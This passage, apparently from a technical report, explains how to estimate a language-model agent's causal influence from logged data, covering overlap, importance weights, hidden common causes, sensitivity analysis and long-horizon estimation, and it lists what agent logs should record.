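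Small differences between the situations that precede each action add up quickly. Suppose an agent uses two actions equally often, and each has a probability of at least 0.1 in every situation. Another result from D'Amour and colleagues implies that the situations before one action can differ from those before the other by at most about 2.5 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence averages the logarithm of how much more probable a situation is before one action than before the other. If every recorded feature added 0.01 bits to what the others revealed, about 250 features would reach the limit, and text embeddings often contain more numbers than that.

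For a language-model agent, the most detailed description of a situation is the exact input to the model. If the software always chooses the most probable token, the input determines the action, and every propensity is 0 or 1. Some overlap remains if the software samples tokens according to their probabilities.

One solution is to leave out details that help to predict the action but don't affect the outcome. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, ask how the tone of an email affects the time it takes to get a reply. An investigator should adjust for the topic, which may influence both tone and reply time, but the complete text also reveals the tone, so adjusting for all of it leaves no overlap between polite and rude emails. Gui and Veitch therefore reduce each email to two numbers, its predicted reply time if polite and if rude, and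 compare emails with similar pairs.

An investigator could treat an agent's situations the same way. This would exclude a ticket number that affects which tool the agent picks but not what happens afterwards. The method still needs logged examples of both actions to fit both predictions.

### Grouping actions that are written as text

An agent's actions also consist of text. If each token of a 200-token email had a probability of 0.8, the whole email would have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Overlap holds formally because this probability isn't zero, but the agent will practically never write the same email again. Most long strings in a log occur only once, and most strings a new policy would write don't occur in it at all.

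An investigator can instead weight groups of actions, defined by categories or embeddings, as *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022) does. Each group's weight is its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. The resulting estimate is correct on average if the group captures everything about an action that affects the outcome. Shimizu and Forastiere (2023) call that assumption unrealistic in *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* and propose a doubly robust version that needs weaker assumptions.

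The workspace example already uses such a group, because "run a script" covers many different commands. Suppose that 60 of the original 100 scripts only read files and the other 40 wrote to them, and that external changes followed 3 of the read-only scripts and 37 of the writing scripts. For a new policy that runs only writing scripts, treating all scripts as one group still gives an estimate of 0.40. With separate groups, each writing script has a propensity of 0.04 and a weight of 25, and the estimate is 37 × 25 / 1,000 = 0.925.

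Finer groups remove this error, but they require larger weights. They can also reveal gaps that broad groups hide. If no logged script deleted a shared folder, a separate group for such scripts would be empty, but the broad group contains 100 decisions and seems to satisfy overlap. The broad group would give 0.40 for a policy that always deletes shared folders.

Grouping commands by what they do and which files they affect makes more sense than grouping them by how similar they look. An investigator can check whether outcomes differ within a group, but only for the kinds of command that appear in the log.

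### Weights that look healthy

The usual diagnostic for weights is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted decisions that would be about as informative as the weighted log:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the original workspace log, the policy "always run a script" gives 100 decisions a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 0. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 10,000 = 100, which is the number of scripts. A policy that runs scripts in 20% of decisions has an effective sample size of 900. In the late-orders example, the policy "always send the email" gives 80 decisions a weight of 2.5 and 20 a weight of 490. The effective sample size is about 21, although the log contains 10,000 decisions.

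A low effective sample size is a clear warning, but a high one is only weak evidence that the log covers what the policy would do. In the log with no scripts, every decision has a weight of 0.5 under the policy that runs scripts half the time. The effective sample size is therefore 500² / 250 = 1,000, the highest possible for 1,000 decisions, even though the log has no information about half of the policy's behaviour.

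Landesberg and Narayan found a similar pattern in their test with 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. The logging system was Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. The four other systems were a clone with a different random seed, the same model with altered instructions, a larger Llama model, and one designed to give confusing, low-quality answers. The researchers compared 13 estimators at five sample sizes and five proportions of graded responses. They repeated each combination 50 times, for a total of 16,250 runs.

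A lightweight automatic grader scored each response. To stabilise the weights, the researchers blended versions of them that could only rise or only fall as this score increased, then rescaled the result to average 1. They also measured coverage, the share of logged responses that are typical of the target model. A response counts as typical if its average surprisal per token (negative log-probability under the target model) is no higher than the 90th percentile for that model's own responses.

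| Version | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, stabilised weights | Tail index, raw weights | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 1.08 | 79.6% |
| Altered instructions | 0.6% | 95.4% | 0.56 | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 0.32 | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 0.13 | 25.6% |

For the altered instructions, stabilising raised the effective sample size from about 30 responses to about 4,700, but the weighted estimates still ranked pairs of versions no better than guessing. This can happen because the effective sample size is calculated from the weights alone. Setting every weight to 1 raises it to 100% of the actual sample size, but then the estimate for every policy is the average of the log.

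Stabilising reduced the typical error by 84%, from 0.160 to 0.025. That figure excludes the unhelpful version, and the remaining versions apparently performed about equally well, so an estimate near the log's average was rarely far off. For a policy that behaves very differently from the logged one, such an estimate could be badly wrong.

The tail index describes how quickly very large weights become rare. With an index of 2, weights above 200 are a quarter as common as weights above 100, and with an index of 1 they are half as common. Below 2, the variance of the weights is infinite and the usual confidence intervals don't apply. Below 1, the average would also be infinite, which is impossible for correct importance weights. The three lowest values therefore suggest that the recorded probabilities were faulty or that the sample was too small to show where the tail ends.

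Landesberg and Narayan recommend relying on logged data only when coverage is at least 70%, and only the clone passed. They blame poor coverage for much of the failure, but their numbers only partly support this. They derive a minimum standard error for weighted estimates. It is the ordinary standard error multiplied by 0.9/√β, where β is the coverage, and by a second factor for how unevenly the log covers the typical responses. They report inflation of 24 to 61 times for the three versions other than the clone. The coverage factor is only 1.3 to 2.1, so most of the inflation must come from uneven coverage. The version with altered instructions had the best coverage of the three and the worst inflation. They acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate coverage problems from unreliable probabilities.

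The 70% threshold is also specific to its purpose, detecting differences of about 0.02 with about 5,000 responses. For estimating possible influence, the larger problem is that the measure covers only typical behaviour. If a new policy deletes the backups in 1% of its decisions, those deletions can all fall within the 10% of responses that the measure excludes. An investigator concerned about deletions has to count them separately.

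### Restoring overlap by changing the question

Trimming removes the situations where overlap fails and estimates the effect in the rest. In the workspace where a rule forbids scripts in folders shared by more than ten people, the investigator would drop those folders and report the effect of scripts in the others. As D'Amour and colleagues note, this changes what the estimate is about unless the effect is the same everywhere. Trimming can also discard most of the log. If a classifier predicts the agent's choice correctly 99% of the time and the investigator wants both actions to have a probability of at least 0.1 in every remaining decision, then by their formula at most 0.01/0.1, or 10%, of the decisions can remain.

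Capping large weights keeps all the decisions but biases the estimate. In the late-orders example, a cap of 100 would lower the estimated complaint rate for "always send the email" from the correct 5.9% to 2%.

A smaller change is to estimate only the effect of the scripts the agent actually ran. This requires that the agent might have given advice instead in those situations, but not that it might have run scripts in other situations. The estimate measures the influence the agent exercised, compared with giving advice.

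Incremental interventions, which Kennedy proposed in 2019, ask what would happen if the agent became somewhat more inclined to take an action. They multiply the odds of the action by a number δ, so that a probability b becomes

δb / (δb + 1 − b)

With δ = 2, the workspace agent would run scripts in 18% of decisions instead of 10%, and external changes would follow 11% of decisions instead of 8.5%. When δ is above 1, no weight can exceed δ. Zivich and colleagues note that the method doesn't need overlap, because an action with a probability of zero keeps that probability. If every choice in the log was certain, the method can only estimate the average outcome under the agent's actual behaviour.

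Sachdeva and colleagues use a related restriction when choosing a new policy from a log. They accept only policies that seldom take actions missing from the log, and found this more practical than banning those actions or guessing their results. This suits a company improving a recommendation system, where items the system never shows are often ones few people would want.

These changes are poorly suited to studying rare actions with large effects. A careful developer blocks dangerous actions or trains the agent to avoid them, so the most dangerous actions tend to have the least overlap. Tamano names safety constraints as a common cause of missing actions. Trimming would drop the widely shared folders, where a bad script could do the most damage. If an agent deletes the backups once in ten thousand decisions, doubling the odds raises the rate to only about two in ten thousand. Raising it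 to half of all decisions takes a δ of about 10,000 and gives each logged deletion a weight of about 5,000, so the original problem returns.

### Finding out why an action is missing

An investigator first needs a list of the actions available to the agent. This list has to come from the agent's configuration, including its tools, the commands they accept and its permissions on each server, because the log can't supply it. The investigator then counts how often each action appears in the log in each kind of situation.

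When a count is zero, the permissions show whether the action could have taken effect. Records of refused requests can also show that the agent is willing to try it. If the server rejected an attempt to delete the backups, for example, only the permissions prevent the agent from succeeding.

If the permissions allow the action and the developer still has the model, the investigator can replay logged situations to the model without executing its responses. An agent that chooses deletion in one of every 10,000 replays on average has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 30,000. With access to the model's token probabilities, the investigator could calculate the probability of a particular command directly. Either method can show that an action is rare rather than impossible, but not what effect the action would have.

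A longer log can reveal the effect of a rare action, although collecting 100 examples of an action taken 3 times in a million decisions would require about 33 million decisions. If the agent never takes an action, the investigator needs source code or a trial to learn its effect. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses the log for the actions it covers and live trials only for the others, which keeps the number of trials to a minimum. The office agent has only one untried tool, but an agent with a command line has far more untried commands than anyone could test. The investigator would have to work on a copy of the system and start with the permitted commands that could do the most damage.

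## Does the log record what the agent's choices depended on?

An action can appear thousands of times in a log that still reveals little about its effects if a hidden common cause, something missing from the log, influenced both the agent's choice and the outcome. Measuring only exercised influence avoids the problem of missing actions but not this one, because it still requires claims about cause and effect. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most work on off-policy evaluation in reinforcement learning assumes there are no hidden common causes, sometimes without saying so.

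### Alerts, thermostats and announcements

Suppose an agent watches a company's servers and posts an alert whenever it expects an outage in the next hour. The servers fail in half of all hours. The agent is always right, but nobody reads its alerts. The log contains the alerts and the outages but not the warning sign the agent relies on, a disk that is filling up. The alerts predict the outages perfectly, so their mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome. But the alerts have no influence, because the servers would fail just as often if the alerts were blocked. Directed information gives the same wrong answer, since the recorded states leave out the disk.

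A hidden common cause can also conceal influence. Suppose the weather would push a room U degrees away from its target temperature, a thermostat applies a correction of A degrees, and the remaining difference is Y = U + A. A perfect thermostat always sets A = −U, so Y is always zero. Because Y never varies, it has no mutual information with A. Yet raising A by one degree, whatever the weather, would raise Y by one degree.

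*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) simulates a slightly imperfect controller that does not respond instantly. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the controller's output had a correlation of 0.002 with the quantity it controlled, which it directly affects, and −0.999 with the outside disturbance, which reaches the controller only through that quantity. Kennaway argues that a controller is designed to make the two effects on the quantity cancel. Many methods for discovering causes in data instead assume that causation leaves a correlation, because they treat exact cancellation as a coincidence. An agent that keeps spending on budget or keeps a website's response time steady is a controller in this sense, so the better it works, the less influence its log appears to show.

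In a third case, the agent's goal is the hidden common cause. A browsing agent has a task that requires one of four pages, each equally often. It writes the name of the page in a status field and then opens the page. The announcement predicts the page perfectly, so the two share 2 bits of information, but changing the text in the status field wouldn't change which page the agent opens, as long as the agent ignores that text. If the agent is a language model that rereads "opening the payroll page", the text might affect which page it opens.

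### Information flow under intervention

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, define a measure that gets these cases right. In the simplest version, the information flow from an action to an outcome is

I(A → Y) = Σ p(a) Σ p(y | do(a)) log₂ [ p(y | do(a)) / Σ p(a′) p(y | do(a′)) ]

The outer sum is over actions, the next is over outcomes, and the one in the denominator is over actions again. The formula is the same as the one for mutual information, except that it uses the probability of each outcome when the action is set rather than merely observed.

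In the alerts example, an outage has a probability of one half whether somebody forces an alert or blocks it, so the ratio is always 1 and the flow is 0. For the thermostat, suppose the weather pushes the room up or down by one degree, equally often. Setting the correction to +1 leaves the room at its target or two degrees above it, and setting it to −1 leaves the room at its target or two degrees below it. Knowing the setting reduces the uncertainty about the temperature from 1.5 bits to 1 bit, so the flow is 0.5 bits.

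| Example | Mutual information (bits) | Information flow (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and outage | 1 | 0 |
| Thermostat and temperature | 0 | 0.5 |
| Announcement and page | 2 | 0 |

No calculation on the log alone can produce the last column. Ay and Polani show this with two systems whose records are identical. In both, two components alternate between 0 and 1 and always have opposite values. In the first system, each component copies the other's last value, while in the second, each reverses its own. Over a single step, the information flow from one component to the other is 1 bit in the first system and 0 in the second.

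Information flow weights each action by how often the agent takes it, so it still measures exercised influence. If an experimenter also holds the weather fixed, the thermostat always makes the same correction. The formula then gives that correction all the weight, so the flow is 0. Finding possible influence requires keeping the interventional probabilities and maximising the flow over the action probabilities. With the weather fixed and two possible corrections, the maximum is 1 bit.

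*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) argues that information flow and directed information violate simple requirements for a measure of causal strength, even in networks of at most three variables. It proposes measuring how much the overall distribution shifts when an intervention corrupts a single causal link. This changes what one calculates from the interventional probabilities, but one still has to obtain them.

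A log can supply them if it contains the right variables. According to Pearl's back-door criterion, a set of variables is enough if the action affects none of them and together they block every non-causal route between action and outcome. Disk space is such a variable in the alerts example. *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus* (Raginsky, 2011) restates the criterion in terms of directed information, which connects it to the measure that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use for whole sequences of actions.

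### One action or the whole agent

The announcement problem affects any measure that uses only an observation, an action and a later observation, including EELMA. In the games that Song and colleagues used, the common cause was a randomly chosen goal that the estimator did not receive as input.

An example in a corridor shows how large the error can be. The agent starts in the middle, and its goal is equally likely to be four squares to the left or four to the right. Its first step reveals which, and therefore where it will be after ten steps, so the measure assigns that step 1 bit of influence. But if somebody had pushed the agent the wrong way at the start, it would have turned round and reached its goal after six steps instead of four. The first step therefore had no influence on where the agent was after ten steps.

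The error should be smaller for actions that the agent couldn't replace or undo. For example, an agent can't enter the administration pages without a valid password, whatever else it does. The error should be largest if the investigator counts the agent's written reasoning as part of the logged action, because almost every step then includes a statement of what the agent plans to do. The error may also explain part of the rise in effective empowerment when Song and colleagues' agents reasoned before moving, since reasoning may have made each move more informative about the goal as well as more effective in reaching it.

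The estimate is better for the agent as a whole than for its individual actions. The exercised directed information that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use covers the complete sequence of actions, and it is the sum of goal revelation and any influence unrelated to the goal. For the browsing agent, goal revelation is 2 bits and the unrelated influence is zero. The total of 2 bits is correct, because the agent did determine which of four pages opened. Scoring its actions one at a time gives 2 bits for the announcement and 2 for opening the page, so adding the scores counts the same goal twice. An investigator can therefore leave the goal out when estimating how much the agent changed, as long as the goal affects the world only through the agent, but needs to include it when identifying which action made the change.

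Adding the goal to the recorded state corrects the scores of single actions, but a competent agent is then so predictable that its scores approach zero, even for the actions that matter.

### What random sampling guarantees

Hidden common causes are a familiar problem in medicine. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati et al., 2020) points out that doctors base treatments partly on what they see and hear, which the patient's record seldom includes. A language model, which has no such private impressions, computes a probability for every possible next token from its input, and the software picks one with a random number generator.

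This supports an argument that doesn't work for human decisions. Parbhoo and colleagues write an action as a function of the state and independent noise. For a language model, the equivalent is

A = f(C, N)

where C is the full context, meaning everything in the model's input, and N is the random number. An angry customer or a full disk can affect the action only by changing the context. If the random number has no connection with the outcome, then

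Y(a) ⊥ A | C

for every action a. A log with the full context therefore has no hidden common cause at that step, and anyone with the model and its settings can compute the propensities.

For some purposes the context isn't necessary. In the late-orders example, the weighted estimate for a policy that always sends the email used only the outcomes and the probability of each email, so it would be the same if the log stored those probabilities but didn't record lateness. The investigator needs the context only to fit an outcome model or to evaluate a policy that depends on the context.

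The argument is sound, but several features of real deployments can break its assumptions.

Software often drops old messages, retrieved documents or images from what it stores. If the log also lacks the probabilities of the agent's choices, anything dropped can be a hidden common cause of those choices and their apparent effects, and recomputing the probabilities from the shortened text gives wrong values. Namkoong and colleagues remark that even automated policies at technology companies depend on unlogged features.

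Many agents reason in text before they act. Once the model has written "I should email this customer", the probability that it sends the email is close to 1. If an investigator treats that reasoning as part of the context, there is almost no overlap, meaning that the agent almost never acts differently in the same context. It is better to treat the reasoning as part of the action and estimate how likely the email was before the reasoning began. The investigator can do this by replaying the model many times from that point and counting how often it sends the email.

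Human approval can make an agent's actions depend on information missing from the log, even when the agent chooses its proposals at random. Such approval is common, especially among new users of Claude Code. Suppose the workspace agent proposes a script in a random half of its decisions and advice in the rest. Half of the shared folders are busy, but the log doesn't show which. External changes follow 10% of scripts in quiet folders and 70% in busy ones, compared with 1% and 9% after advice. A member of staff approves scripts only in quiet folders, and the agent gives advice when a script is rejected. In the log, external changes follow 10% of the scripts that ran, but they would follow 40% if the agent always ran scripts.

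**Unrecorded settings.** A company might send requests from its premium customers to a larger model that writes more emails. If premium customers also complain less, the routing rule creates a hidden common cause of emails and complaints. An unrecorded setting that varies for reasons unrelated to the outcome is less harmful, because it makes the recomputed propensities wrong but doesn't create another link between the action and the outcome.

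Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. This leaves nothing for a hidden common cause to influence, but it also removes overlap.

### A complete record of a perfect thermostat

The thermostat has the same problem. Adding the weather U to the log removes the hidden common cause, but the thermostat always makes the same correction for a given kind of weather. The log contains no cold hour without heating, so we can't learn from it what would happen in one. The data perfectly fit both the true rule, Y = U + A, and a rule under which the room stays at its target temperature regardless of the weather and the thermostat's actions.

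The effect of heating is easier to estimate from the log of a less precise thermostat. Suppose each correction is randomly 0.1 degrees too high or too low. Among hours with the same weather, the room is 0.2 degrees warmer when the correction is 0.2 degrees higher, which matches the true effect of one degree of warming per degree of correction. The investigator needs both the random errors and the weather record. Without the weather record, a straight line fitted to the log would suggest that one degree of correction warms the room by only 0.01 degrees, because the errors account for about 1% of the variation in the corrections.

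When a developer makes an agent more consistent, its log becomes less informative about actions the agent didn't take. Randomising a few harmless choices restores some of the lost information.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

If the log is already incomplete, an investigator can ask how far a hidden common cause of a given strength could change the result. This is sensitivity analysis. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, uses a common version based on odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). The investigator chooses a number Γ of at least 1 and assumes that

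1/Γ ≤ [odds of action a given s and u] / [odds of action a given s] ≤ Γ

Here, s is the recorded situation and u is the hidden factor. If Γ is 1, the hidden factor doesn't affect the agent's choice. If Γ is 2, knowing the hidden factor could at most double or halve the odds that the agent makes a given choice.

In the original workspace log, which had no approval step, external changes followed 40 of the 100 scripts, and scripts had a propensity of 0.1. To allow for a hidden factor, we give each of these scripts an extra weight between

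b + (1 − b)/Γ and Γ + b(1 − Γ)

where b is the propensity. The weights must average 1. With Γ = 2, they can range from 0.55 to 1.9. The lowest possible rate of external changes comes from giving the 40 scripts with a change the minimum weight, which makes the rate 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22. The highest comes from giving the other 60 the minimum weight, which makes it 1 − 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.67.

| Γ | Probability of a script, depending on the hidden factor | Rate if the agent always ran scripts | Rate if it always gave advice |
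|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 7–14% | 28–58% | 4.8–5.3% |
| 2 | 5–18% | 22–67% | 4.8–5.5% |
| 3 | 4–25% | 16–76% | 4.7–6.0% |
| 8 | 1–47% | 8.5–87% | 4.6–8.5% |
| No limit | 0–100% | 4–94% | 4.5–14.5% |

These ranges don't include sampling error. At Γ = 8, the lowest rate for scripts and the highest rate for advice are both 8.5%, the same as the rate in the whole log. Scripts could have no more effect than advice only if a hidden factor were at least that strong. Namkoong and colleagues call such a threshold the design sensitivity and consider it one of the easiest ways to interpret this kind of analysis.

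The late orders suggest caution even about a factor of 8. The office agent sent the email in 1% of all decisions and 40% of those about late orders, so lateness multiplied the odds by 66. An analysis with Γ = 3 would have greatly underestimated the danger of leaving lateness out of the log. A doctor's unrecorded hunch may shift the odds of a treatment only a little, but one sentence in a prompt can determine whether an agent takes an action. The log can't show how large Γ should be, because it doesn't record the hidden factor, but knowledge of the environment can help. Bruns-Smith adds a second limit, on how strongly the hidden factor can affect what happens next, and finds that it narrows the ranges considerably.

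### Instruments and proxies

An instrumental variable affects the action but is unrelated to the hidden cause. When people approve an agent's actions, the randomly sampled proposal can serve as one.

In the example with busy and quiet folders, external changes follow 9.5% of script proposals and 5% of advice proposals. The difference, 4.5 percentage points, is the effect of proposing a script. Only half of the proposed scripts ran, so dividing by 0.5 gives 9 points as the effect of running one. Comparing the scripts that ran with all the advice the agent gave would have given only 3.7 points, because more of the advice went to busy folders.

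The method requires several assumptions:

- The proposal is independent of the hidden cause, which random sampling provides once one accounts for the context.
- Proposing a script makes it more likely that one runs, and never prevents one that would otherwise have run.
- The proposal affects the outcome only through the action that takes effect. This fails if a member of staff rejects a script and then edits the files by hand.

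The 9-point effect is for quiet folders, where the staff approved scripts. Scripts have a much larger effect in busy folders, where none ran, so the effect across all folders is 35 points. An estimate corrected with an instrument can therefore be right about the influence the agent exercised and still leave out most of the influence it could have had.

A proxy is a recorded trace of the hidden cause. Suppose an agent tends to email angry customers. The log doesn't measure anger, but it records whether a customer's message used capital letters for emphasis and whether the customer had already phoned the support line, which are both proxies for anger. Among customers who got an email, those who used capitals were 3 percentage points more likely to have phoned and 6 points more likely to complain later. Each one-point difference in the likelihood of having phoned thus corresponds to a two-point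 difference in the likelihood of complaining.

Among customers who used capitals equally often, those who got an email were 4 points more likely to have phoned and 10 points more likely to complain. Anger accounts for 8 of those 10 points, and the email accounts for the other 2.

This calculation assumes that capitals are related to phone calls and complaints only through anger, that the agent didn't take the phone calls into account, and that all the effects are proportional. It also fails if another hidden cause is reflected in neither trace. Bruns-Smith notes that most work on hidden causes in reinforcement learning assumes enough about the hidden structure to recover the true effect. Without such an assumption, we can only estimate a range for the effect.

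### Hidden causes that last for a whole task

Small errors can accumulate over several decisions. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which the actions have no effect. In a version for agents, half of all projects are easy and always succeed, and the other half are hard and always fail, whatever the agent does. The log doesn't record the difficulty. At each of ten steps, the agent either continues alone or asks for a review. It continues with a probability of 0.59 on easy projects and 0.41 on hard ones, so the odds of continuing are about twice as high on easy projects.

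After a single decision, 59% of the projects on which the agent continued succeed, compared with 41% of those on which it asked for a review. The odds of success grow by a factor of √2 each time the agent continues. After ten decisions, the success rate is 97% for projects on which it always continued and 3% for those on which it always asked. An investigator would conclude that reviews do serious harm, and a longer log would only make that conclusion look more certain.

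The effect depends on the hidden factor persisting, as a project's difficulty or a user's skill does. Bruns-Smith compared persistent factors with ones that change independently at every step. In a small navigation test, ignoring hidden factors gave a new policy a value of −0.36, compared with −0.50 for the old policy. Allowing for a changing factor lowered the new policy's guaranteed value only to −0.41, which was still better than the old policy's value. A method that also allowed for persistent factors could guarantee only −2.39, even though the factor influenced only the first decision in both analyses.

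Recording the probability of each choice would remove the bias in the review example, even without a record of difficulty. However, a run's weight is the product of ten separate weights. For a policy that always continues, a run in which the agent continued every time would have a weight of about 210 on an easy project and about 6,700 on a hard one.

### What a log must contain

Developers can prevent many of these problems by deciding what to store before the agent starts work. A log that is meant to support causal conclusions should contain:

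- **The sampled action and its probability**, calculated with the settings in force at the time. If the agent reasons before it acts, the developer should also keep a copy of the model so that somebody can replay the decision from before the reasoning.
- **The complete input**, in the form in which the model received it, including standing instructions, memories, retrieved documents and images.
- **The model version and sampling settings**, together with the rule that selected them.
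- **The action that took effect**, with a note of who approved, changed or rejected the proposal, and why.
- **The task and its origin**, along with anything that the user or other agents did towards the same end.
- **The outcomes of rejected proposals**, since an instrument needs them as much as the outcomes of approved ones.

Complete inputs may be expensive to store and may contain private information. A developer who can't keep them should at least store the probability with which the agent chose each action. This takes up almost no space, and analysts can use it to correct for influences on the agent's choice that nobody thought to record.

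## Do the estimates hold up over long tasks?

An agent can do more with fifty actions than with one. For example, it can request access, wait for a reply and read a configuration file before changing something. Task length is therefore the third factor that distinguishes the approaches. A method that works for single decisions may fail on long tasks, even if the log covers every action and records everything the agent's choices depended on.

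Measuring influence one action at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because two agents can differ greatly over a whole task without differing much at any one step. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a small language model before and after training on tasks with many turns. In the same situation, the trained version chose the better next action only 46.8% of the time in a programming task and 42.8% of the time in a game. But after the researchers inserted a mistake, the trained version completed 38.5% of the programming tasks and 51.3% of the games, compared with 22.9% and 38.6% for the untrained version. Much of the improvement was in recovering from errors, which takes several steps to show.

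### How importance weights grow

The weight of a task is the product of the weights of its decisions. Suppose the target policy requires one particular action at each step and the logging policy takes that action half the time. After 20 steps, only one logged task in 1,048,576 matches the target throughout, and it has a weight of 1,048,576. A log of 100,000 tasks would have a 91% chance of containing no match, and the weighted estimate would then be zero.

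Smaller changes in policy cause the same problem, but it builds up over more decisions. If the workspace agent ran scripts in 20% of its decisions instead of 10%, the effective sample size would be 90% of the log for a single decision and 0.9ᵀ of the log for a task of T independent decisions.

| Decisions per task | Tasks that match, if the log takes each required action half the time | Effective size of 1,000 tasks, if scripts rise from 10% to 20% |
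|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 900 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 590 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 349 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 122 |
| 50 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 5 |

This growth is usually called the curse of horizon, a name from *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018). Updating a language model can cause it even when each new action looks ordinary. In a study by Zhu and colleagues on a set of command-line tasks, the untrained model gave the trained model's actions only slightly lower probabilities than it gave its own. Over a complete successful task, however, the trained model's text was about e²²⁸, or 10⁹⁹, times as probable under the trained model as under the untrained one. That text includes written reasoning, so the ratio for the actions alone would be smaller.

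One improvement costs nothing. An action can't affect outcomes that came before it, so the outcome at step t needs only the weights up to step t:

V_step = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ (w₁ × … × wₜ) Yₜ

Jiang and Li's estimator for several decisions already multiplies the weights in this way. In a 20-decision task, this raises the effective sample size of 1,000 tasks from 122 to 590 for the outcome of the fifth decision, but leaves it at 122 for the last. This is a problem for studying influence, because an agent may spend its early steps gaining access and make the important change at the end.

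### Weighting by how often the agent visits each state

Liu, Tang and colleagues weight single steps instead of whole sequences. Let d(s) be the share of its steps that an agent spends in state s. The weight of a logged step is

[d_π(s) / d_b(s)] × [π(a | s) / b(a | s)]

where the first ratio corrects for how often each policy reaches the state and the second for what it does there.

Suppose an agent sometimes has administrator access. It requests access in 10% of the steps where it lacks it, and always has it by the next step. After each step with access, it loses access with probability one half. In the long run, the agent has access in one-sixth of its steps. A target policy that requested access in half of the steps without it would have access half of the time. The ratio of the target policy's visits to the agent's is therefore 3 for steps with access and 0.6 for steps without.

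Both policies behave alike once they have access, so each step with access has a weight of 3. A step without access has a weight of 0.6 × 5 = 3 if the agent made a request and 0.33 if it didn't. No weight exceeds 3, however long the agent runs. If external changes follow 40% of the steps with access and 5% of the steps without it, the estimated rate for the target policy is 22.5%, compared with 10.8% in the log.

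In practice, nobody has run the target policy, so the investigator has to infer how often it would visit each state. Liu, Tang and colleagues use a balance condition: among the logged steps that lead to a given state, the average weight must equal the ratio of visits for that state. In the example, the steps that lead to access are requests and steps after which access didn't lapse. Both have a weight of 3, so the average matches the ratio of 3 for access. Text observations seldom repeat, so the condition is hard to check state by state. The method therefore trains the weights against a second function that picks out the states where the condition fails.

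The main benefit is that the log no longer has to contain the whole sequence. It can show how the agent gets access in one task and what happens once it has access in another. The Tower of Hanoi, which Song and colleagues used in their experiments, is an example. With four disks and three rods, it has six possible commands at each step, so there are about 470 billion sequences of 15 commands. But the disks have only 81 possible arrangements, which gives 486 combinations of an arrangement and a command. A log that contains all 486 is enough to work out where any sequence leads.

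### When the state leaves something out

The improvement depends on the Markov assumption, which is that the recorded state contains everything from the past that still affects what happens next. In *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kallus and Uehara (2019) calculate how much this assumption helps by deriving the smallest error that any well-behaved estimator can achieve.

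They show that if the whole history may matter, the curse affects every such estimator, not only importance weighting. For tasks that never end, with a discount factor of 0.9, their formula gives a finite error for the workspace policy that runs scripts in 20% of decisions and an infinite error for the policy that always runs them. If the current state is enough but the environment's rules may change from step to step, the weights usually grow much less, and the squared error shrinks in proportion to the number of tasks. If the rules also stay the same, the squared error shrinks in proportion to the total number of steps, so 1,000 tasks of 50 steps can count as 50,000 observations. Even one very long task can then be enough, if the effect of the agent's starting point fades over time and the log covers the states the target policy would visit.

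This method can fail if the state leaves out something that affects the outcome. Suppose a payment goes through only if the agent copied down an account number before submitting the form. The agent copied it in half of the logged tasks, and the target policy always copies it. If the log describes the later state only as "payment page", both policies reach that state in every task and do the same thing there, so every step on that page has a weight of 1. The estimated success rate is then 50%, although the target policy's true rate is 100%. Multiplying the weights across each task would have given the right answer, because tasks with the number would have a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 0.

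This choice is difficult when the agent is a language model, because its decisions depend on its whole context, which often includes everything it has done in the task. If the investigator treats the complete context as the state, almost every state occurs only once, and the ratio of visits to a state is the product of all the earlier weights, so the curse of horizon returns. A shorter description keeps the weights small but may omit the account number. The investigator can test a description by checking whether earlier actions still help predict what happens next once the description is known. The test covers only the kinds of history in the log.

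State weights also can't correct for states the agent never visited. Liu, Tang and colleagues assume that the logging policy visits every state, but the office agent has never been in a state without backups.

### A lower bound for passive data

Could a cleverer method find the most effective behaviour from an ordinary log? Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in the worst case it can't do so without an enormous amount of data. For an environment with S states, A actions and tasks of H steps, the required number of logged tasks is at least of the order of

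A^min(S−1, H) × ln(1/δ) / ε²

Here ε is how far the chosen policy may fall short of the best one, and δ is the accepted probability that it falls short by more than ε.

The proof uses a kind of combination lock with a series of stages. At each stage, one action leads to the next stage and every other action leads to a dead end. The correct action is always the one the logging policy takes least often, so with A actions available, the agent takes it at most 1/A of the time. Two environments share this lock and differ only in the result of the last action, which is good on average in one and bad on average in the other. The log can be used to tell them apart only if the agent gets through every stage. With four tools and ten stages, an agent that chooses at random does so about once in a million tasks.

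The task is much easier for a person who can choose the actions. Each failed attempt rules out one tool at one stage, so there can be at most three failures per stage, and about 30 attempts are enough to learn the combination.

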